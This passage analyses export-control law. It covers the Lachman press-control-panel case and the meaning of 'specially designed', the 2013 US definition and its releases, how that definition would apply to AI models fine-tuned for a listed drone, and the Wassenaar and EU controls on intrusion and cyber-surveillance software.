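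Prosecutors also wanted to show the jury documents about India's missile programme, but Woodlock excluded thirteen exhibits because he did not want "a missile case". The First Circuit upheld him before the trial in *United States v. Lachman* (1995). The list described the panel by its relationship to a certain kind of press, not by what the buyer meant to make with the press. If the panel was not on the list, exporting it did not break this law, however strongly officials objected. The judges allowed that the buyer's plans might have some bearing on what the panel was designed for. They also observed that the choice of 4.9 inches "pretty much shows" that someone at the company knew about the listing.

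### Two readings of "specially designed"

The phrase "specially designed" appeared more than 100 times in the 1988 control list, and the Commerce Department had not defined it. The defendants argued that a control is specially designed for a large press only if it is made exclusively for large presses. The government's reading covered any control designed so that it could run a large press, whatever else it could run. The choice between these readings probably decided the case. Woodlock thought the evidence would not have supported a conviction under the defendants' reading, because the panel could also operate the 4.9-inch press.

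The judge gave the jury a version of the broader reading, under which the panel qualified if it was designed partly to run a large press and had "the effective capacity" to do so when it left.

After the verdict, the defendants gathered much support for their reading. Most important were the minutes of an April 1975 meeting of the Coordinating Committee on Multilateral Export Controls (COCOM), which they obtained through a trial in Germany. The United States and its allies used COCOM to agree on strategic goods to keep from the Communist bloc, and the listing for presses derived from its list. At the meeting, which concerned machines for making turbine blades and jet engines, the American delegation said that "specially designed" meant equipment "used solely for a particular purpose".

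Former Commerce officials swore they had understood the phrase the same way. One of them, Richard Sheil, said he had given exporters that definition at public seminars. Two people remembered him giving it at a conference in San Diego in March 1988, a month before the panel left the country.

The record also contained evidence for the government's broader reading. In 1978 the American delegation had told COCOM that a metal-forming press could be specially designed for the aircraft industry even if another industry could use it. The government eventually conceded that some licensing officers had applied the exclusive-use reading to some goods, but argued that they had done so mainly for electronics and had read the phrase more broadly for industrial machinery. Woodlock was not persuaded, because the machines discussed in 1975 were industrial machinery.

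The defendants' other main source was the Missile Technology Control Regime, an arrangement that seven governments formed in 1987 to restrict exports useful for missiles. In 1991 its members defined three levels of connection between a product and a purpose. The last column shows how each definition applies to the panel if control of a large press is the restricted purpose.

| Missile regime's phrase | What it requires | The regime's example | Would it cover the panel? |
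| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Specially designed | Unique properties for a set purpose | Missile equipment with no other function or use | No, because the panel also ran the small press |
| Designed or modified | Properties, resulting from development or modification, that fit it for a purpose; other uses are allowed | A coated pump made for a missile that can also carry other corrosive fluids | Yes |
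| Usable in, or capable of | Suitability for the purpose, even if nobody designed it for that | A military-specification memory circuit that would work in a guidance system | Yes |

The defendants said that "specially designed" had always had the meaning given in the first definition. Bruce Webb, a Commerce engineer, said that the definition was new and deliberately narrow. The defendants had some support from a 1990 letter in which the chairman of an industry committee advising the department warned that the phrase "can be inadequate to capture items that are dual use". His warning suggests that not everyone read the phrase broadly at the time.

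In 2003 Woodlock threw out the convictions without adopting the exclusive-use reading. He concluded that several readings would have been reasonable, but that the department had never settled on one for this listing, and that a court could not imprison people under a definition the judge had put together for the trial. He called the defendants' conduct "reprehensible" and had no doubt that they had set out to exploit the loose wording.

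### Intent plus capability

The government appealed, and in 2004 the First Circuit reinstated the guilty verdicts. Dictionaries supported both readings, so the judges chose the one that better served the export statute, which Congress had passed to protect national security without unduly restricting trade. Under their test, a device is specially designed for a controlled item if its maker intended it to work with that item and it can do so.

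The intent requirement keeps the rule from covering every standard part that happens to fit a controlled machine, and the capability requirement excludes a device that could never run a large press, even if its maker hoped it would. A device that meets both requirements is covered even if it also has a lawful use, much as the seller of a bong is still liable even though the buyer could put flowers in it.

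The court rejected the exclusive-use reading mainly because it would make evasion easy. A manufacturer could free almost any accessory from control by giving it a harmless second use, and Fiber Materials had needed only a switch to do this with its control panel. The argument is convincing for accessories like this one, where the second use is easy to add and takes nothing away from the first, but less convincing where a product has to lose some of its restricted function to gain the lawful one.

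The judges also rejected the missile regime's definition. The regime had adopted it three years after the export. The Commerce Department had also labelled its own copy "MTCR context", which suggested that the definition applied only to missile-technology listings, and the listing for presses was not one of them.

### Whether exporters had fair notice

Woodlock's objection deserves weight despite the reversal. Dhir, the government's main witness on what the phrase meant, testified that it had never been clear and that exporters should ask the department about it. The department kept its answers confidential to protect business secrets, so other companies could not learn from them. In 2001 the department's inspector general reported that officials and exporters were still interpreting the phrase in different ways. The jury had been told to convict only defendants who knew that the panel needed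 a licence, but Woodlock thought this was no real protection when the rule did not identify what it prohibited.

The First Circuit answered that only formal, public statements by the department could create the kind of confusion that excuses a defendant. The 1975 minutes were secret and the seminar remarks were informal. If such remarks counted, people who planned to break the law could attend seminars and ask questions designed to support a later defence. The judges added that companies in this business consult lawyers, and that Fiber Materials could have asked the department for an advisory opinion.

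That answer is harsh on an honest exporter who had listened to Sheil in San Diego. A company would have to work out from a statute's purpose a reading that some of the officials administering the statute did not share.

But these defendants had weak grounds for complaint, because at trial they did not claim to have relied on the exclusive-use reading. They had an affidavit supporting it from a former Commerce official, but chose not to call him as a witness. In 2008 the First Circuit acknowledged that the case would have been more difficult if they had told the jury they believed in that reading when they shipped the panel. The court also reported that some of the officials who had sworn to an exclusive-use reading later told the government that this panel would still have needed a licence. These officials seem to have had general-purpose goods in mind, not equipment adapted for a restricted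 machine.

The export lawyer Clif Burns raised a more practical objection in the Export Law Blog's *"Specially Designed" May Not Mean What You Think It Means* (2007). An exporter may not know whether the power supply in an uncontrolled machine would also run the controlled version. If it would, Burns asked, how is anyone to tell whether the maker intended that or it "just happens to work"? In *Lachman*, the evidence of intent was a letter, a copied design and three idle controllers. A manufacturer that fits an oversized power supply because the larger model is cheaper would have the same capability without the intent. It would need no licence under the court's test, but might have trouble proving its intent to an investigator years later.

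The Commerce Department later cited the decision as a source for the meaning of "specially designed", as Stephanie Hart, an export compliance director, pointed out in comments to the department. But when the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed its own definition in *"Specially Designed" Definition* (2012), officials wanted wording that would not require anyone to "divine the intentions of the original designer".

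### The sentences and the last appeal

Woodlock refused a new trial and sentenced the defendants in November 2005, more than ten years after the verdict. Under the federal guidelines, which were by then advisory, the range was 41 to 51 months in prison for Lachman and 51 to 63 months for Subilia, who Woodlock found had committed perjury three times on the witness stand. Woodlock sent neither man to prison and gave each three years' probation. Lachman, aged 72, had to spend the first year in home detention. Subilia had to spend six months in a halfway house and then a year in home detention. Woodlock fined Lachman, Subilia and Fiber Materials $250,000 each.

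The judge based his leniency on the long delay and on his finding that the defendants could not have foreseen more than a minimal effect on India's missile programmes. The U.S. Department of Justice stressed that the buyer was the project developing Agni, India's main nuclear-capable ballistic missile. It also stressed that India's defence research organisation had since listed a carbon-carbon heat shield among the project's achievements. That listing does not show whether this press made the shield. In March 2007 the Commerce Department also barred the two men and Fiber Materials from exporting until November 2015.

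On appeal, Lachman argued that the government had not proved he knew what the panel could do. The evidence of his knowledge was circumstantial. He had spoken with Subilia about the project every day and had told the Indian laboratory that he would handle the licence requests himself. He had also said of Commerce officials that he would "get around those sons of bitches" by having parts made wherever he pleased and assembled in India. He said this after the panel had shipped, but the First Circuit thought a jury could believe he had the same attitude throughout the deal. The jury could also infer that he had not asked the department for a ruling because he expected the answer to be no. The court upheld the convictions in March 2008. The government had already dropped its own appeal, which argued that the sentences were too light.

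## The 2013 US definition of "specially designed"

For twenty-five years after the panel left for India, the Commerce Department had no general definition of "specially designed". It wrote one as part of a larger reorganisation that began in August 2009, when President Obama ordered a review of export controls. Officials decided to move less sensitive military equipment from the State Department's Munitions List to the Commerce Control List. The Munitions List covered many parts in broad terms, such as anything "specifically designed or modified" for a military aircraft. Without an equally broad phrase on the Commerce list, officials would have accidentally removed controls on some of those parts.

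The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (2013) reports that companies in the same industry were reading "specially designed" in very different ways. Some applied the missile regime's exclusive-use definition to everything they sold. Others treated a part as specially designed if they had altered it even slightly to fit a controlled product. Some commenters told the bureau (BIS) that the phrase had a natural meaning and needed no definition, but BIS took the variety of readings as proof that it had no natural meaning. Two commenters cited the 1975 COCOM minutes. BIS replied that COCOM had ceased to exist in 1994 and that an exclusive-use rule would not protect national security.

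Officials would have liked to replace "specially designed" with lists of named parts. But the international control lists on which the American one is based use the phrase extensively, and BIS expected replacing it to take many years and require other governments' approval. When BIS asked the public whether such lists were feasible, it received four comments, two of which stressed the difficulty. So it wrote a definition instead. Officials wanted one that would lead ten people with the same facts to the same answer. Drafts came out in July 2011 and June 2012, and the final version took effect on 15 October 2013.

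### The two catches

The current text, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Definitions of Terms*, is a catch-and-release rule. Paragraph (a) has two broad catches, and paragraph (b) has six releases.

Paragraph (a)(1) catches an item if its development gave it properties that are "peculiarly responsible" for meeting or exceeding the performance levels, characteristics or functions described in a list entry. In the regulation's example, an entry covers equipment specially designed to set off explosive charges electrically. A garage door opener sends a coded signal that makes another device act, so someone could use it to set off a bomb. It falls outside the entry because its range is short and its coding is less advanced than detonation equipment usually needs. The entry would cover a transmitter with a longer range, coding that prevents interference and signals specific to blasting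 caps.

This is mainly a capability test. The properties must result from development, meaning all work before serial production, but the designer's purpose is irrelevant. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Specially Designed FAQs* (2014) explain that (a)(1) is the entire test for a complete product. The six releases apply only to parts, components, accessories, attachments and software.

Paragraph (a)(2) catches any of those five things if it is "for use in or with" a listed product. The test is the part's relationship to the product, regardless of what the part can do. The 2012 draft caught a part or component only if the listed product needed it to function as designed. Commenters asked whether a military vehicle needs its airbags or anti-lock brakes in that sense. BIS settled the question by dropping the requirement, so the paragraph now covers parts that seem unimportant too.

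The draft also applied the words "as a result of 'development'" to every catch. Stephanie Hart objected in ION Geophysical's *ION Comments on "Specially Designed" Definition* that this was "simply another way of saying design intent", and that exporters would still have to guess what the original designer had wanted. The final text keeps "as a result of 'development'" only in (a)(1).

After that change, only the words "for use" in (a)(2) distinguish a part that is for use in a listed product from one that merely could be used there. BIS had said in 2012 that being "capable of use in" a controlled product was not enough to make a part specially designed. It gave the example of a general-purpose computer chip, which would not be specially designed even if a manufacturer put it in a controlled product. Under the final text, an exporter who is unsure about the distinction has to rely on the releases.

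### Releases based on rulings, hardware and the market

An item that meets any one of the releases is not specially designed. In the table, "lightly controlled" means that the list restricts a product only for anti-terrorism reasons, the lowest level of control.

| Clause | What it frees | What it turns on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (b)(1) | An item that officials have formally classified as unlisted, or under an entry that does not use the phrase | An official ruling |
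| (b)(2) | Fasteners, washers, spacers, insulators, grommets, bushings, springs, wire and solder | The type of part |
| (b)(3) | An item equivalent to one used in an unlisted or lightly controlled product that has gone into production | Market facts and capability |
| (b)(4) | An item developed for listed products and also for unlisted or lightly controlled ones | Design intent |
| (b)(5) | An item developed for no particular product or type of product | Design intent |
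| (b)(6) | An item developed for both lightly controlled and unlisted products, or only for unlisted ones | Design intent |

The ruling release, paragraph (b)(1), preserves past decisions and lets an exporter ask for a new one. Only this paragraph lets an exporter argue that a part is too trivial to control. Semiconductor Equipment and Materials International (SEMI), a trade association, had complained that a pipe should not be treated differently from the same pipe with a fitting on it. A company that makes such assemblies can now apply for a ruling, but the Commerce, State and Defense departments must all agree to it.

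Paragraph (b)(2) excludes basic hardware from the definition without requiring anyone to examine a part's history or market. BIS gave the example of a nut plate that a shipbuilder modifies for a new vessel. The plate remains excluded because it is still the kind that might hold self-assembly furniture together. The Industrial Fasteners Institute wanted assurance that a different size, material or coating would not turn a bolt into a controlled item, and the final text excludes this hardware "regardless of 'form' or 'fit'".

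The production release, (b)(3), depends on which products a component has been used in. In an example from BIS, a company designed a radiator in the 1980s for large military transport vehicles. After the price fell, a manufacturer used the same radiator in an unlisted fire truck that went into production in 2010. The radiator is no longer specially designed, even though its designer had only military vehicles in mind. Because the original purpose is irrelevant to this release, an exporter can use it for a component whose development records have been lost.

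The two parts being compared must have the same function and performance. Their form and fit must be the same or "equivalent", so a part may be reshaped, but only to make it fit. BIS gives the example of a fuel pump from a lightly controlled aircraft. The release still applies if a company reshapes the pump to fit a military aircraft, but not if it also uses stronger materials so that the pump can work at higher pressure. SEMI and ASML, whose Dutch parent company makes the machines that print computer chips, wanted to compare performance alone. The Forging Industry Association pointed out that a crankshaft in a submarine's compressor and one in an armoured vehicle's engine could perform identically and differ only in dimensions. BIS allowed changes for fit but refused a general exception for minor changes, because a change that is trivial in one product may matter in another.

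The production release has no minimum number of sales, so a company could put a part from a listed product into a small run of civilian goods and claim the release. This is harder than printing a label, because the company would have to make a real product that uses the part.

### Releases based on the designer's intent

Three of the releases depend on purpose, which BIS had hoped exporters would not have to investigate. They respond to a problem with the 2011 draft, under which a part made for both controlled and uncontrolled products, or for no particular product, had no settled status until somebody used it. A general-purpose valve could have become controlled if its first buyer happened to build military aircraft. The releases avoid this by basing the part's status on what the developer knew beforehand.

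The mixed-use release, (b)(4), would cover a valve developed for both a listed aircraft and an unlisted farm sprayer. The general-purpose release, (b)(5), covers an item developed with no knowledge that it was for a particular product, such as an F/A-18 fighter, or a type of product, such as aircraft. A typical example would be a stock bearing that the maker offers to any industry. The low-control release, (b)(6), would cover a gasket developed for both a lightly controlled tractor and an unlisted pickup truck, but not one developed only for the tractor.

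The mixed-use release does not require the unrestricted use to be the main one. Suppose the engineering firm expects to sell 950 valves for the listed aircraft and 50 for the farm sprayer. If it developed the valve for both, all 1,000 are released. Rolls-Royce had suggested wording that covered parts used "exclusively or predominantly" in military products, which would probably have kept this valve controlled. BIS had set out to avoid tests based on a part's predominant market. As a result, the release may cover a product like the press control panel in *Lachman*, which could run an unlisted press as well as a listed one, provided the maker had documented both purposes.

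An exporter who uses any of these three releases must have documents written during development that, "in their totality", establish the claim. The regulation's examples include concept designs, marketing plans, declarations in patent applications and contracts. Without such documents, the exporter cannot use the release, even if the claim is true. BIS acknowledged that this requirement was stricter than many companies had understood the existing rules to be, but argued that it made the rules more predictable. It refused a request to add military specifications to the examples because such specifications generally do not decide an item's status.

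The document rule works well against one version of the declared-purpose loophole, in which a seller invents an innocent purpose after officials start asking questions. It is weaker against a company that knows the rule when it begins work, which can write a civilian marketing plan for customers it never expects to have. Investigators would then have to find documents that contradict the plan, such as a contract with a single military buyer. The rule can also penalise an honest firm that kept poor records.

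Changes in the market after development do not affect these releases. If a company develops a pump for civilian and military aircraft and later loses all its civilian buyers, the pump remains free from the control. BIS reasoned that no market share exists while a product is in development, and that an item's status should not change with its later use. Under drug paraphernalia law, by contrast, ordinary scales may become paraphernalia in a shop where most buyers are drug dealers. Such a rule would be difficult for exporters, who would have to reclassify their products as their customers changed.

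A reseller has to prove the same history as the manufacturer, using development documents from whoever developed the item or some other reliable source. BIS advises a company without this knowledge to try the other releases, especially the production release, and to reconsider if documents turn up later. BIS maintained that this put no greater burden on resellers than common compliance practice already did. That may be true of a distributor with a close relationship to the manufacturer, but a dealer in surplus parts could own an ordinary component and have no way to prove what it was developed for.

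### Listing dangerous items by name

The government can also control an item by listing it directly. Without that further protection against dangerous exports, these releases would be reckless. BIS said that when an item is significant enough to control whatever its designer intended, it is "the U.S. Government's obligation to positively list that item". If radiators like the fire truck's posed a military risk, for example, officials could name them on the control list, and they would then need a licence whether a company put them in a fire truck or a tank. The list already covers some general-purpose chips this way, describing them by their technical performance.

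Under this principle, officials use capability entries for dangers they can describe in advance and the intent-based term "specially designed" for supporting parts they cannot practically list one by one. This benefits honest designers of general-purpose goods, because the government has to identify the danger first.

It also means the list can be out of date, because officials have to notice a dangerous ability, describe it in measurable terms and often persuade other governments to adopt the same entry. Until they do, a general-purpose part with that ability is not controlled if its developer kept the right documents. This delay is tolerable for radiators, which change slowly, but more worrying for products whose makers discover new abilities only after building them.

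### Objections to catch and release

Most commenters thought the 2012 draft was better than its predecessor, but SEMI called the catch-and-release structure "intrinsically complicated" and argued that a definition should just state what a term means. ASML objected to treating almost every component as special and then exempting most of them. Both wanted the definition to rely almost entirely on (a)(1). Where an entry contained performance levels, a part would be caught only if it was peculiarly responsible for reaching them. The American Association of Exporters and Importers also wanted less attention to design intent and more to the characteristics that give an item its military function.

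BIS replied that a simple part can matter if a sophisticated machine cannot run without it. A government that wants to ground a foreign military aircraft has reason to control its crude spare parts as well as its advanced ones. This is a good argument for (a)(2). BIS also said that "peculiarly responsible" was too subjective to be the only test for parts. This is less convincing, because the same phrase is the only test for complete products.

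Other critics doubted that the government should apply one definition everywhere. The Information Systems Technical Advisory Committee, which advises the Commerce Department, wanted to remove or replace the phrase in most of the list, partly because other countries had not adopted the American definition. ASML warned that if an ordinary component needed a licence only when it passed through the United States, companies would have a reason to keep it out of the country. BIS answered that the government could define the phrase for itself as long as it met its international commitments. BIS also said it would keep replacing the phrase with named items where it could.

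Hart inferred that BIS meant its draft to agree with *Lachman*, and noted that BIS had also called it compatible with the missile regime's definition. ION Geophysical argued that the draft could not be consistent with both. The final definition differs from both. It controls many parts that have other uses, which the missile regime's wording would not, and then releases some parts that the *Lachman* test would have controlled.

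### A vision model built for a drone

The definition was written with hardware in mind, but both catches and most of the releases also apply to software. To see how it might work for artificial intelligence, suppose that the control list covers a certain long-range drone and any software "specially designed" for it. A company trains a vision model on labelled aerial photographs so that this drone can steer by landmarks when it loses its satellite signal. Assume for now that the model and the program that runs it count as software.

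Paragraph (a)(2) covers the model because it is software for use in a listed product. Paragraph (a)(1) would also cover it if the list entry described steering without a satellite signal. None of the releases applies, because officials have made no ruling on the model, it is not a fastener, no unlisted drone uses an equivalent model, and the project's documents mention only the listed drone. The company needs a licence wherever the entry requires one.

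Different facts would reverse this result. If a manufacturer put the same model in an unlisted crop-survey drone and began production, the production release would free the model, even though the company had trained it for the listed drone. If the company had planned from the start to sell the model for both drones and had documents to prove it, the mixed-use release would free the model before anyone built the crop-survey version. Both situations are plausible because a crop-survey drone can also lose its satellite signal. To control the model anyway, a government would have to follow its own principle and list that steering ability by name.

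### A general-purpose model adapted for the same drone

Suppose another company trains a general-purpose AI model on text and images to answer questions, read documents and write code. A drone manufacturer then fine-tunes the model on labelled aerial photographs until it steers the listed drone as well as the purpose-built model does.

The original model is probably not caught, since it was no more "for use in" the drone than a general-purpose chip would be. If an official did consider it caught, the general-purpose exclusion should release it, provided the developer's documents showed no particular product or type of product in mind. This exclusion could apply even if the developer knew that drone manufacturers would be among its customers, because BIS says that a part developed for machine tools, medical equipment and aircraft can be general-purpose. If that knowledge did rule it out, the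 mixed-use exclusion would probably apply, because the developer also had many unlisted uses in mind.

The fine-tuned model is different because fine-tuning is more than a later use of the original. The Bureau of Industry and Security states in its definition of "technology" that modifying the design of an existing item creates a new item. A note to the production release similarly treats a new version with different basic performance or capability as being in development again. The drone manufacturer could still argue that the original developer's intent settled the model's status for good, since later use does not count. On the better reading, though, officials should look at what the manufacturer knew when it adapted the model. It knew exactly which drone the model was for, so the general-purpose release would not apply to the adapted version.

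This reading covers reconfiguration only if somebody exports the model after adapting it. A foreign drone manufacturer could obtain the original, uncontrolled model and fine-tune it in its own country. The exporter would have sent a general-purpose product, and the controlled version would not have existed when the file crossed the border. The definition would not stop that transfer, although an end-use control might still apply if the exporter knew about a prohibited weapons project.

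If the original model were good enough, the drone manufacturer might not need to fine-tune it and could use only written instructions and some connecting software. Paragraph (a)(2) would catch the connecting software, because it is made for the listed drone. The unchanged model would remain free of export controls, even though it supplied nearly all of the drone's ability to steer.

These answers could change under list entries worded "specially designed or modified", which SIPRI discusses. The fine-tuned model has been modified for the drone, and the American releases are exceptions only to "specially designed", so an exporter who relied on a release under such an entry would be taking a risk.

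### Where the text does not fit a stand-alone model

Both hypothetical models are built into a drone, so officials can compare them with a listed product. A model that runs on ordinary servers and finds software flaws is not part of anything on the list, so paragraph (a)(2) would not apply to it. Paragraph (a)(1) applies only where a list entry uses the phrase "specially designed" and describes some performance or function. Without such an entry, the definition does not cover the model, however dangerous it is.

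It is also unclear whether a trained model is software or "technology". The Bureau of Industry and Security defines software as a collection of programs fixed in a tangible medium. The code that runs a model clearly fits this definition, but it is debatable whether the weights alone are a program. They might instead count as technology, which means information necessary for purposes such as developing, producing or using an item. Such information can take the form of models, formulae and tables. SIPRI also thinks that algorithms, training data and trained models could conceivably be technology.

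Paragraph (a)(2) and the six releases cover software but not technology. Controls on technology apply when the information is "required" to achieve or exceed the performance levels, characteristics or functions of a controlled item. BIS took the "peculiarly responsible" wording in (a)(1) from its definition of "required", so this is again mostly a capability test. Documents showing a second, civilian purpose could therefore release the drone model's weights from control if officials classified them as software, but would not help if officials classified them as technology.

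The production release is also hard to apply to AI models. For software, it defines "form" as the design, logic flow and algorithms, and "performance capability" as how effectively the software performs a designated function. Fine-tuning can make a model much better at steering a drone without changing its design. Comparing form would then show no difference, so officials would have to rely on performance tests. These are hard to carry out for a general-purpose model, because nobody has designated one function for it. The release also depends on development ending and production beginning, but an AI company may keep training a model after customers start using it.

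### Reading intent from training data

SIPRI suggests that exporters look for signs of purpose at each of four stages in a model's development: setting the model's goals, acquiring and preparing data, choosing a learning method, and training the model to adjust its weights. Basic learning algorithms give little evidence of purpose, because they have so many applications that they would rarely meet the "required" test even if the finished model did. Data preparation gives more evidence, because developers structure, label, reduce and augment raw data to get good results, and each choice can fit the data set more closely to the model's intended task.

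This evidence could be excellent for the purpose-built drone model. Thousands of aerial photographs labelled with landmarks and flight angles would show its purpose more clearly than a marketing plan. They would also be harder to fake, since a company that prepared misleading data would get a worse model. The labellers' instructions might well qualify as documents written during development.

The method works less well for general-purpose models. SIPRI makes an exception for learning algorithms that use large sets of unlabelled data, where developers leave fewer signs of a particular goal. An official would find little about drones in the general-purpose model's original training data, but the photographs used to fine-tune it would be much more informative. The method therefore works best on the adapted version, provided officials can see how it was adapted.

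Data preparation is evidence of what a developer wanted, but it may not reveal abilities that nobody planned. SIPRI does not propose it as a replacement for the usual export assessment. It recommends that governments publish guidance on when models, data and algorithms meet the "required" and "specially designed or modified" tests, and suggests new list entries for sensitive AI technologies such as facial recognition, with technical parameters that would make the related models and training data easier to classify. Such entries would apply the listing principle to AI, but officials would first have to decide which abilities to name and how to measure them.

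## Export controls on hacking and surveillance software

Governments have already tried to restrict software by putting a dangerous capability on a control list. In December 2013, the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed to control the tools behind "intrusion software", meaning programs that break into computers and phones. They revised the entry four years later because its wording fit defensive security work about as closely as it fit spyware.

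The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of about forty states that keeps common control lists for conventional weapons and dual-use goods. It drew up its first lists in 1996, two years after COCOM ended. Members change the lists by consensus at a meeting each December, and each government then writes the changes into its own law.

### What the members agreed in 2013

France and Britain proposed the new entries, according to the Export Compliance Training Institute's *Cyber-Surveillance Export Control Reform in the United States*. The drafters had products such as FinFisher in mind. Just Security reported that FinFisher's parent company marketed it to secret police agencies as a way to install spyware covertly by exploiting weaknesses in software updates.

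The definition of intrusion software has two parts. First, the software must be specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools, such as antivirus products and firewalls, or to defeat "protective countermeasures". Protective countermeasures are techniques for running code safely, such as sandboxing, which confines a program to a small part of the machine. Second, the software must either extract or alter data, or change a program's normal course so that it carries out instructions from outside. Notes to the definition exclude several ordinary tools, including debuggers and software for tracking lost devices.

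This definition does not depend on who uses the software or whether the computer's owner has agreed to its use. It can cover both an exploit that a bank's security team writes to test the bank's servers and one that a secret police force uses on a journalist's phone.

The members then left intrusion software itself off the list and controlled the equipment and software specially designed to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with it. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Changes made to the lists 2012–2016* explains that each instance of intrusion software is different and that any infected device could become an export violation. A traveller who took an infected laptop abroad, for example, might have broken the law. Just Security adds that the drafters were trying to separate exploits from surveillance software, which takes more labour and a fairly extensive supporting system to run.

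As the one exception to this approach, the members also controlled the technology, or technical information, "required" for developing intrusion software. This caused much of the later trouble, because information about how to exploit a flaw includes much of what someone needs to repair it.

### The 2015 American proposal

In the Federal Register's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015), BIS proposed adding these entries to American law. Its examples of covered items included penetration-testing products, which companies use to attack their own networks and find weaknesses, and proprietary research on vulnerabilities and how to exploit them. Exporters would have needed a licence for every country except Canada, with almost no exemptions.

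BIS planned to refuse most applications to export products that included or supported rootkits, which hide an intruder's presence, or zero-day exploits, which use flaws unknown to the software's maker. Applicants would have had to explain how their product prevented such uses or admit that it allowed them, and hand over source code on request. To soften the effect, BIS promised favourable treatment for many American subsidiaries and for the governments of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It admitted that it did not know the rule's impact, and asked companies whether it would harm their legitimate research.

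BIS received almost 300 comments and later summarised three main complaints in the Federal Register (2021). Commenters said that the entries were too broad and did not accurately describe the items governments wanted to control, that the licensing burden would fall on legitimate transactions that improved security, and that the control on technology could "cripple legitimate cybersecurity research".

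Suppose a researcher in Texas finds a flaw in a South Korean company's phone and writes step-by-step instructions for exploiting it. Under the proposal, her unpublished write-up could have counted as technology for developing intrusion software, and she might have needed a licence to send it to the one company able to repair the phone. If the flaw was new, officials might also have started from a presumption of refusing a licence to export any tool she built to demonstrate it. The licence requirement would not have stopped criminals who had found the same flaw, because they would not have applied.

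The digital rights group Access Now, however, reviewed technical documentation of existing products and concluded that the Wassenaar controls were narrowly tailored to technologies with no purpose except surveillance. That may accurately describe what the drafters wanted, but it does not fit the American proposal, in which BIS itself listed testing products as covered. In *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again*, Ruohonen and Kimppa (2019) trace the dispute partly to the fact that governments, by controlling intrusion software, were implicitly dealing with vulnerabilities and exploits, which they had not regulated before.

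### The 2017 revision and the 2021 rule

The United States decided not to amend its proposal because the problem was in the international text. American negotiators returned to Wassenaar in 2016 and 2017, and the members published three significant changes in December 2017. BIS included a further exemption of its own when it added the entries to American law in October 2021.

| Change | Part of the rule altered | Effect |
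| --- | --- | --- |
| "Command and control" replaces "operation" and "communication with" (2017) | The catch | A program no longer falls under the entry merely because it communicates with intrusion software |
| Note on vulnerability disclosure and cyber incident response (2017) | A release for technology | Researchers can share details of a flaw or an attack with the people who will deal with it |
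| Note on updates (2017) | A release for software | Frees products designed for, and limited to, basic updates and upgrades |
| Licence exception for Authorized Cybersecurity Exports, or ACE (2021) | A release in American law | Frees most exports, depending on the destination, the buyer and the expected use |

The disclosure release would solve the Texan researcher's problem. It covers identifying or reporting a vulnerability to those responsible for fixing it, or analysing it with them, if the purpose is to resolve it. She can send her write-up to the phone company without a licence, but the release does not apply if she sells the same write-up to a broker who supplies spyware makers. Whether it applies depends on the recipient and the purpose, not on the technical content.

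This release covers only technology. A penetration-testing product that directs exploits on a client's computers still appears to fit the entry for "command and control" software, so its seller has to rely on ACE.

ACE covers most countries, but not those under the tightest American restrictions. An American company could generally send a testing product of this kind to a bank in Brazil without a licence. It would need a licence to send it to a private testing firm in China, but not to a private bank, insurer or hospital there. Most sales to the Israeli government would need a licence, but the company could send the product without one to Israel's national incident response team to help it deal with an attack.

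No buyer qualifies if the exporter knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the product to interfere with a computer system without the owner's permission. This is a sensible place to draw the line, since the owner's permission separates a penetration test from a break-in that uses the same tool and technique. A seller who learns of a planned break-in can't rely on the words "security testing", but a buyer who lies convincingly can still get the product.

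BIS expected the rule to produce about 170 new licence applications a year, at a total paperwork cost of $2,520. It had no trade data for the new entries, so it estimated 50 of the 170 from broader export figures. Its calculation also omits the time companies spend working out whether they need a licence, which may be the larger burden. BIS expected 1,010 shipments a year under the new entries to qualify for ACE, but DLA Piper's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2021), a law firm's analysis, calls the exception "highly fact-specific" and useful only for a narrow subset of transactions. The rule took effect in March 2022, after BIS delayed it by 45 days.

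### The European test of main purpose

The European Union copies the Wassenaar entries into its own control list, so exporters there need a licence for listed hacking tools even if the buyer's use is lawful. *Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2021), which took effect in September 2021, adds a catch-all control for cyber-surveillance items not on the list. To count as a cyber-surveillance item, a dual-use item must be "specially designed to enable the covert surveillance of natural persons" through data held in or passing through computer and communication networks. An item can qualify even if it does only one step of the surveillance, such as collecting or analysing the data.

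An unlisted item of this kind doesn't automatically need a licence. National officials can require one by telling the exporter that the item is or may be intended for internal repression or serious violations of human rights or humanitarian law. An exporter who becomes aware of such an intended use must notify the officials, who then decide whether to require a licence. The rule combines a design-intent test for the product with an end-use control for the sale.

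The European Commission published guidance on these terms in October 2024. Under the Council of the European Union's *Guidelines on the export of cyber-surveillance items under Article 5* (2024), an item is "specially designed" if covert surveillance was "the main purpose" of its development and design. It can have other uses, but its technical features must be suitable for covert surveillance and objectively enable it.

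This reading falls between the two that the parties argued over in *Lachman*. A product with a second use can still be controlled, whereas the missile regime's definition would exempt it. But a secondary intention to enable surveillance is not enough to make a product subject to control, though it might be under the First Circuit's test. The reading also differs from the 2013 American definition, which lets an exporter with the right documents exempt a part made mainly for listed products. If a company builds a network tool for both advertisers and secret police, European officials have to decide which purpose was the main one, and the guidelines do not explain how to weigh them.

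The guidelines treat marketing that mentions covert surveillance as a red flag, along with reports that buyers have misused similar products. A company can remove such language from its brochures more easily than it can remove the features its customers pay for. Companies can more easily avoid controls by declaring a harmless purpose for products such as traffic analysers, whose features suit both network security and spying.

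The duty to notify also applies only if exporters know about the intended abuse. The guidelines require "positive knowledge", and a theoretical risk is not enough. Exporters must investigate the buyer, the destination and the product's potential for misuse under the same guidelines, but a company that finds only vague grounds for suspicion may still have no duty to report them.

### Cameras, faces and network traffic

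Products with ordinary uses mostly fall outside the European definition. According to the regulation's preamble, items used purely for billing, marketing, quality control, user satisfaction or network security generally do not pose the relevant risks. Routers and switches with standard security functions also fall outside the definition, although the guidelines advise manufacturers to remain vigilant because of reports of misuse.

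Under the guidelines, a street camera is not a cyber-surveillance item, even if a government uses it to watch crowds, because it films people directly instead of taking data from an information system. A whole system that combines cameras with AI or large-scale data analysis could be one. An exporter therefore can't classify a camera network by the cameras alone, and a customer who adds the AI later may create a system that nobody reviewed at export.

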